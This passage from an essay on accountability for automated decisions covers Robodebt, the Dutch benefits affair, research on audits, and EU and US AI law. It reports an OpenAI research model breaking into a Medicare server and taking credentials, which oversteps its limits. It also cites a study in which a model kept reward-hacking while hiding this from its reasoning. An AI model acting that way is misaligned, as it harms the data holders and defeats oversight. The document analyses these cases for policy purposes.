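The steps that are hardest to undo should come last, so an earlier failure leaves less to repair. A compensating action is also a new action that can go wrong. If the agent sends £90 to the wrong card and then pays the right customer, the second payment has to pass R2 and R3 like any other, and its record should identify the payment it corrects.

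Some harms cannot be undone. If an agent publishes a patient's medical history, the hospital can delete the page and pay damages, but people will still have read it. For such actions, the effort should go into checks before the agent acts.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used software to reclaim welfare payments that it believed people should not have received. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. It made hundreds of thousands of errors, and a long public inquiry later documented how they happened.

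The benefit a person was entitled to depended on her earnings each fortnight. The department that ran the scheme had yearly income figures from the tax office, so it divided a person's income by 26 and treated the result as her earnings in every fortnight. If this average was higher than the income she had reported, and she did not supply evidence to the contrary, the software calculated a debt.

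In an invented and simplified case, a student receives A$500 a fortnight for half a year while she earns nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, she owes nothing, because she had no income while she was claiming. But the software would average her A$26,000 over the whole year and treat her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight. That would reduce each payment by A$400, so over 13 fortnights it would calculate a debt of A$5,200.

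An expert who reported to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explained in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings all year, which was least accurate for people without full-time hours and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. The commission concluded that averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The scheme reached back to 2010–11, so some people had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove a figure the department had never checked.

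### Why complaints did not stop it

Many people complained, and the department could reduce or cancel a debt when someone produced the payslips. But this corrected only that person's debt, and the department kept applying the same income-averaging rule to others.

Several institutions could have stopped the Robodebt scheme sooner. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal its losses, so no higher body gave a public ruling. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide. Reversing a wrong decision promptly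 is normally good, but here it helped shield the averaging rule from a court ruling.

Officials also ignored advice that the scheme was unlawful, as The New Daily (2023) reported from the hearings. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that they engaged in "behaviour designed to mislead and impede" the Ombudsman when it investigated. The scheme ended only after a second claimant, Deanna Amato, took her case to the Federal Court. The government conceded in November 2019 that her debt had no valid basis.

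The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It wrongly recovered over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* breaks down the 2020 settlement into more than A$720 million in refunds, A$400 million in dropped demands and A$112 million in compensation. The compensation averaged about A$280 a person.

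Victims returned to court after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. That is more than four times the original compensation, largely because the inquiry had uncovered conduct by officials that the victims could not have proved on their own in 2020.

Repair and penalties have been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. The Commission also found that Scott Morrison, who took the plan to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had failed to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed about it. He rejects the finding. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had left, including two former heads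 of the department. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

TRT World puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion, paid by taxpayers, including the victims. It also reports the inquiry's finding that the scheme caused at least three known suicides.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair followed a similar course, with worse results for many families. For years the Dutch tax office treated small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, as grounds for demanding back a whole year's childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. To help choose which applications to check, it used a risk model that took account of whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Until 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the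 tax office's strict reading of the law, so parents who appealed usually lost. The Australian tribunal, by contrast, rejected the department's rule, but the department carried on using it.

The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but its leading party won the election two months later and Mark Rutte remained prime minister. Parents whom the authorities recognised as victims could receive at least €30,000 without having to prove each loss. A flat sum saves people from arguing again over old paperwork. But far more people applied than officials had expected, and many waited years for a full settlement.

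### Telling the people affected

Robodebt's victims at least knew that somebody had made a decision about them, but when an AI agent acts on its own, the organisation that runs it may be the only one that knows it has acted.

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. After having trouble finding the figures, the model found a way to run commands on a server behind the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model retrieved internal files and credentials and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

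The portal belongs to Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address for public tip-offs. Staff read the message about a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

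Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that 84 days passed between the first access and the email. About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI noted the incident, and 29 passed afterwards. A law requiring companies to report incidents within three days of learning about them would have removed most of the 29 days, but it would not have shortened the first 55. It might also discourage companies from looking for incidents, so a duty to notify needs to be paired with a duty to monitor. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged a team for urgent review.

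OpenAI apologised on 28 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the response "was not good enough". He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it is better to notify people with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

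His reason for waiting had some merit, since early notices are often wrong, but waiting didn't prevent errors. The September email stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Since the late notice needed correcting anyway, an early one would have served the agency better.

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. In November the government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report rapidly, with legislation due in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review behind the plan only recommended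 that officials consider reporting rules. OpenAI is not expected to face penalties, and companies that report in time should receive some protection from them, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. Air accident investigators similarly protect witnesses who give information by keeping their statements from prosecutors.

Late notice also happens outside AI companies. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that Services Australia took 50 days or more to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of the 165 data breaches it reported between 2018–19 and 2024–25.

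To notify people, the refund shop would write to every customer refused because of the mistyped R1. In the letter, the shop should identify the decision, admit the error, state what it will pay, and explain how to dispute the amount. Better still, it could enclose the refund so that nobody has to claim it twice.

### Do consequences change what people do?

In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychological research on people who expect to have to justify their judgements, and found that this accountability often doesn't improve thinking. People who know what their audience wants tend to shift their judgement towards it. People who learn that they must explain a decision only after making it tend to defend it. People held accountable only for results may put more money into a failing project to justify what they have already spent.

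Accountability was most likely to make people think more carefully and self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. The audience also had to be well informed, care about accuracy and how people reached the decision, and have a legitimate reason to ask. More careful thought did not always produce better judgements, because people who tried harder sometimes gave weight to irrelevant information. Most of the studies were laboratory experiments, often with students, who had much less to lose than a bank manager.

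A manager who approves refunds under R2 meets few of these conditions if the owners ask questions only when money goes missing. The owners could tell her beforehand that they will review a random sample of her approvals and refusals and ask how she checked them.

Field experiments give firmer evidence about organisations. Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages building roads with public money. Before work began, he told some of them that government auditors would definitely inspect the project, when the usual chance was about 4%. To measure missing money, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared that with the official accounts. The certain audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on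 average.

The auditors' threat was credible because officials risked prosecution and the auditors presented their findings at a public village meeting. Theft continued, though, and audited projects hired more relatives of the people in charge, which was harder to detect in the accounts. The difference between audits and meetings suggests that customer complaints alone may be a weak check on an AI system.

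It also matters who chooses the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and these firms tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. METR and Redwood worked unpaid, but at OpenAI's invitation and from its data, so the Gujarat result is a reason to want auditors whom the company doesn't choose.

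### Why a fine works on a shop and not on its agent

Gary Becker's 1968 economic account of crime explains deterrence as a comparison between the gain from breaking a rule and the expected cost. If the shop keeps £85,500 by repaying only those who complain, and a regulator has a one in ten chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed £855,000 to make repaying everyone cheaper. If the chance is one in two, that threshold falls to £171,000. Research on crime also suggests that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Records that link each decision to a rule version raise that likelihood, because a regulator who finds one wrong refusal can demand a search for the rest.

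The threat of a penalty works only on someone who has something to lose and can act differently to keep it. That includes a firm and its staff, but the firm has to pass the threat on for it to reach the people who make decisions. A £500,000 fine that comes out of shareholders' returns may not change how the head of customer service works.

Fining a language model takes nothing from it. A threat in its instructions may change its answers, as other wording does, but a mistake doesn't make the model more careful afterward unless someone changes something. People have three main ways to make such a change.

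Withdrawing a permission is the fastest response, because the shop can take away the payment tool within seconds. It can also give the tool back later. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and served stored copies of web pages instead. It also paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models. Withdrawing a permission removes the opportunity for harm but also makes the system less useful.

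Retraining comes closest to teaching the model a lesson because it changes what the model tends to do, but it can teach the wrong lesson. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this pressure, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. A shop that retrains its agent should therefore test the agent's behaviour on old cases and similar new ones, without relying on its explanations.

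Retirement replaces the model altogether. In a comparable case, authorities grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. American regulators let it fly again in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the flight software and pilots' training. The grounding protected passengers, and because it cost Boeing billions, it also gave the manufacturer a reason to take more care. The shop should keep a copy of a retired agent, without access to any tools, so that someone can rerun its decisions when the next complaint arrives.

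### When accountability does harm

Officials often complain that they spend more time explaining their work than doing it. In *Does Public Accountability Work?*, Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008) took this complaint at face value for the sake of analysis and described four signs of overload. The demands take up an extraordinary amount of time, many of the criteria contradict each other, and the standards go far beyond good practice in the organisation and others like it. The standards also encourage people to pursue the measure instead of the goal, or to subvert the system.

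In an "accountability trap", people get better at satisfying the bodies that hold them to account without getting better at their work. The EU's database of platform decisions may already be an example in AI, since many of its billions of statements tell the user almost nothing.

Medicine supplies evidence of more serious harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that doctors had responded by operating more on healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up with worse results. Other researchers credit New York's reports with a fall in deaths, so the net effect is in dispute. Still, surgeons have a reason to turn patients away if they are held accountable only for the deaths of those they operate on.

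The refund shop could create the same bias. If the manager has to explain every refund that goes to a fraudster but never a refusal, her safest policy is to refuse anything unusual. Her decisions will look better while honest customers lose money. A developer who fears blame might also add an approval step just to have someone else to blame.

The worst cases support defenders of accountability. Bovens and colleagues note that too little accountability has historically been the larger concern, especially for governments. Robodebt fits this pattern even though a tribunal, an Ombudsman and parliamentary committees all examined it, because none of them could force the department to change the averaging rule, and officials misled one of them. More reports to the same bodies would have added work without giving them that power. One forum with the authority to suspend the rule after the first adverse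 rulings could have spared people years of wrongful debts.

The burden of recording also depends on whether a person or software does it. A clerk who has to fill in nine fields for each refund will resent it and start copying old entries, which software won't do. Reviewing the records still takes people's time, which is a reason to examine a random sample closely instead of asking a manager to glance at everything.

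Much of the dispute is about the purpose of accountability. Bovens and colleagues distinguish three purposes: democratic control, preventing abuse of power and helping organisations learn. A strict audit may expose abuse but hinder learning, which is why aviation keeps safety investigations separate from blame. The shop could keep its investigation of the typing error in R1 separate too. If nobody has asked a question about one of its monthly reports in a year, it could drop the report and spend the hours checking refusals.

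## What do current laws and standards demand of AI systems?

The refund shop could adopt most of these safeguards, but few laws would require it to. Laws on AI mostly apply to uses that can seriously harm someone, or to the few companies that build the most powerful models, and the shop's refund agent fits neither category. To bring the shop under these laws, suppose it also sells in the EU, lets customers pay in instalments, and uses a second AI agent to decide who is creditworthy.

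### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products like medical devices and AI for a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, policing, public benefits and credit scoring. The list covers an agent that scores people's credit but not one that handles refunds.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. According to *Article 12* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the log is meant to help identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and help the deployer watch how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

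Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the developer must design the system so that people can interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. In practice, companies tend to point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, argues that the real evidence is a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in and a route for escalating problems.

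Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to a national regulator, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, so a credit agent that discriminated against one ethnic group could trigger a report, but a single mistaken refusal probably wouldn't. The developer may send an incomplete report first, which removes the reason OpenAI gave for its late notice to Services Australia. Article 73 doesn't require the developer to tell the people affected.

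The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the main elements of the decision and the role the system played. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, notes an exception for systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply.

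### A right that almost nobody can use yet

These duties were due to start between August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them a week before the first date. The logging and oversight duties now apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring
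- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products
- 2 August 2030 for older systems meant for public authorities

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 73 and 86, which are in a different chapter of the Act and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But both cover only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the article that defines those. It also exempts systems that enter use before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means that if the credit agent refuses a customer in October 2026, no deployer owes her an explanation, even though Article 86, which gives her the right to one, is in force. A court might interpret the Act in a way that gives the right some effect sooner.

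The exemption could last for years. If a developer sells one copy of a credit system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. The recital explaining this gives no test for a "significant" change, so a company that replaced the language model inside its credit agent could not be sure whether the exemption still applied.

The postponement is partly due to delays in the technical standards. A developer that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without such a standard, it has to work out for itself what counts as a sufficient log. An international standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025.

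The Omnibus did strengthen one forum, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and mainly supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It can now order a company to explain its system, preserve data and admit outside auditors, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The office has five years to act on a breach, but the logs may be gone after six months, so it has to order their preservation early.

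### What an explanation must contain

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions when a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents or a law allows it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Refusing someone credit is significant enough to be covered, but refusing a £90 refund probably isn't.

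Another article entitles a person to meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision. Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of their own case, until the Court of Justice settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The company that produced the assessment would not explain it, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. According to BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, the Court recognised a genuine right to an explanation that people can use to challenge the decision.

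The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the shop that deployed the credit agent could tell a customer that it would have accepted her if her income had been €200 a month higher. To give a true answer, the shop would have to rerun the case with the higher income, which is close to the counterfactual test for faithful explanations. A company that claims a trade secret can't simply refuse to explain. It has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

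Of the instruments covered here, this one comes closest to requiring disclosure of the rule behind a decision. The customer learns that her income mattered and perhaps by how much, but the shop does not have to tell her which version of its credit policy was in force or who approved it.

Article 22 of the GDPR also covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so the right it grants does not apply if an employee gives the agent's recommendation real consideration before refusing. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to help in such cases because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output. BEUC reads Article 86 as not applying wherever the GDPR already provides an explanation. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc before the AI Act was adopted questioned how much the new right added, but concluded that it could still be useful.

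### American laws on the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also covers audits, which matter because a published framework does little unless someone outside the company checks it.

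These laws deal with disasters rather than individual decisions. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not have counted unless it met that last condition. A thousand wrong refusals by the credit agent certainly would not count.

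California's privacy regulator has written rules that come closer to the GDPR. From 1 January 2027, businesses must tell people before using software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or healthcare. People can ask how the software reached its result and, in some cases, refuse its use.

Federal agencies must follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which gave them a year to implement it. For "high-impact" AI, such as software that largely determines who gets a benefit, an agency must test the system, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. It must also offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum allows waivers and does not bind private companies.

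The newest American measure, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", has the least legal force. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies joined voluntarily and no court can enforce the accord, so a company that ignored its auditor would mainly risk embarrassment.

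### Voluntary frameworks and standards

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, deals more directly with agents than the other instruments here. It advises organisations to restrict what an agent can reach before deployment, require human approval at important steps, give each agent an identity tied to a person or department, and divide responsibilities among developers, deployers, tool suppliers and users. The refund shop's three rules and named manager would fit this advice well. However, the framework is guidance, and it devotes much less attention to how an outsider can get a wrong decision corrected.

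NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and groups the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. In February 2026 NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which includes its unfinished work on agents' identities.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published standards on AI management systems (42001), risk (23894), impact assessment (42005), the life cycle of AI systems (5338) and the duties of a governing board (38507). A company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets 42001. The auditor checks how the company manages AI, not individual decisions. Koch, working from public descriptions of these standards, concludes that an organisation can satisfy them while its AI agent still lacks effective controls at run time.

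He proposes turning each broad goal into a control with seven parts. For R2 these would be the refund agent, the payment, the customer's card, a daily total above £200, the instruction to ask the manager, the record of her approval, and the head of customer service as owner. Of these, voluntary frameworks most often leave the last two vague. Even this list leaves out the version of the rule.

ISO standards and NIST's framework can bind a company indirectly. A customer can write them into a contract, and the EU can adopt an international standard as the accepted way to comply with the AI Act.

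### A log of events may leave out the rule

Suppose the credit agent's log contains the entry "14:31:42, application 7702, score 0.41, refused". This might well satisfy Article 12, because it helps the developer notice if scores drift and the deployer see that the system is working. It doesn't show that the pass mark was 0.45, that somebody had raised it from 0.40 the day before, or who did so. A developer may choose to log these details, but the three purposes in Article 12 concern the system's safety and operation, not what a customer needs to dispute a decision.

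The AI Act demands much more of remote biometric identification, such as police searching for a face in recorded video. The log must contain the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified it. When police use such a system to search for a particular suspect, they generally need authorisation from a judge or a similar authority within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data. These rules name the people who verify a match, limit the use, require outside review and provide a partial remedy. EU lawmakers chose to write these detailed duties for a use where a mistake could lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

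### Duties written for one system at a time

The AI Act assigns duties to the developer and deployer of a system. Suppose a shop's credit agent asks another company's agent to estimate a customer's income, and that agent buys data from a third company. If the estimate is wrong, the shop's log contains the figure it received, and the other two companies hold the rest of the records. Each company has to keep only the logs under its control, and only if its own system counts as high-risk.

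Article 25 of the Act requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, and the Omnibus adds fines for breaking this duty. Such agreements work when the developer chooses its suppliers in advance, but less well when an agent finds a service for itself in the middle of a task. If a bank's advisory agent passed inside information to another company's trading agent, neither company's log alone would be enough to show the breach.

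The Omnibus mentions agentic AI in a list of codes that outside assessors use when they apply for approval to check high-risk systems. The agentic AI code describes what the assessor is competent to examine and creates no duty for the agent's developer.

European data protection law has dealt better with decisions that involve a chain of companies. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court then placed the duty to explain on the company that calculated the score, although a phone company had refused the contract. A customer can therefore ask the scoring company for an explanation, if she knows which company produced the score.

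### The person has to know

A right to ask for an explanation is useless to someone who doesn't know a decision was made about them. The credit agent might hide the "pay in instalments" button from a customer it had rated a poor risk. She would see a normal checkout page and have no reason to ask for an explanation.

The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions, usually in a privacy notice that few will read. From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will also require people to be told when a high-risk system is used to make or help make decisions about them. The formal right to an explanation came before this duty. The duty doesn't require anyone to tell a customer that a decision went against her or that she may ask why. American credit law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants both.

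The European consumer group BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If a deployer thinks it owes no explanation, it would have to give its reasons for refusing within a short deadline. Consumer groups have an interest in stronger rights, but the proposal fits the evidence from Robodebt, where correcting only the debts that people challenged left many others uncorrected.

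Third parties are even worse off. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of an AI booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The person who sent the agent may have a complete record, while the passenger has no notice and no reference number for a complaint. Only two of the 63 public documents they examined clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly described how to challenge it.

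### Why lawmakers have not asked for more

The Omnibus gives cost as the main reason for the delays it introduces. Standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities that would assess and supervise high-risk systems, so companies faced a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected. The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff, because a strict duty weighed most on small firms. Companies previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support it. The Commission must publish a template for monitoring systems after sale, but developers do not have to use it.

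American opponents of stricter rules worry that the US will lose ground to China and that companies will have to follow fifty sets of state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But not all businesses want fewer controls. A 2026 KPMG survey cited by Kaptein and colleagues found that 75% of leaders at large companies put security, compliance and auditability among their most critical requirements for using agents.

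Other objections to a general duty to record the governing rule are stronger. Standards bodies write for every technology at once, and an X-ray classifier has no rule like R1 to cite. Longer logs also mean keeping more personal data, which the GDPR discourages. These are reasons against one list of fields for all AI systems, but much weaker reasons against a list for decisions that grant or refuse people something under a written policy, where the software already has to use the rule and can record its version with almost no extra work. The delay in standards is a better reason to postpone the AI Act's certification procedures than to leave the governing rule out of the logs for those decisions.

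The table compares the main instruments with the four requirements. "Partly" means that the instrument covers some cases or contains a similar provision.

| Instrument | Binding, and from when | Governing rule | Responsible party | Enforced limits | Reconstruction and remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, events only | Developer and deployer, with trained overseers | Partly: people must be able to stop the system | Partly: six months of logs, incident reports, explanation on request |
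| GDPR | Yes, since May 2018 | Partly: the principles actually applied | The organisation that controls the data | Partly: restricts fully automated decisions | Explanation on request, human review, compensation |
| California and New York laws on large developers | Yes, since January 2026 and from January 2027 | No | The developer | Partly: the developer's own framework | Partly: reports of severe incidents |
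| California rules on automated decisions | Yes, from January 2027 | Partly: the logic used | The business | Partly: a right to refuse in some cases | Partly: explanation on request |
| US federal memorandum | On agencies only, since April 2025 | No | The agency | Partly: human oversight | Partly: human review and appeal |
| White House accord | No, signed September 2026 | No | The company, through a board committee | Partly: internal controls | Partly: an external auditor |
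| Singapore's agentic framework | No, published January 2026 | No | Yes, divided along the chain | Yes, recommended | Partly: monitoring |
| NIST risk framework | No, published January 2023 | No | Partly: assigned roles | No | Partly: incident handling |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only through contracts, published December 2023 | No | Partly: assigned roles | No | Partly: audits of management |
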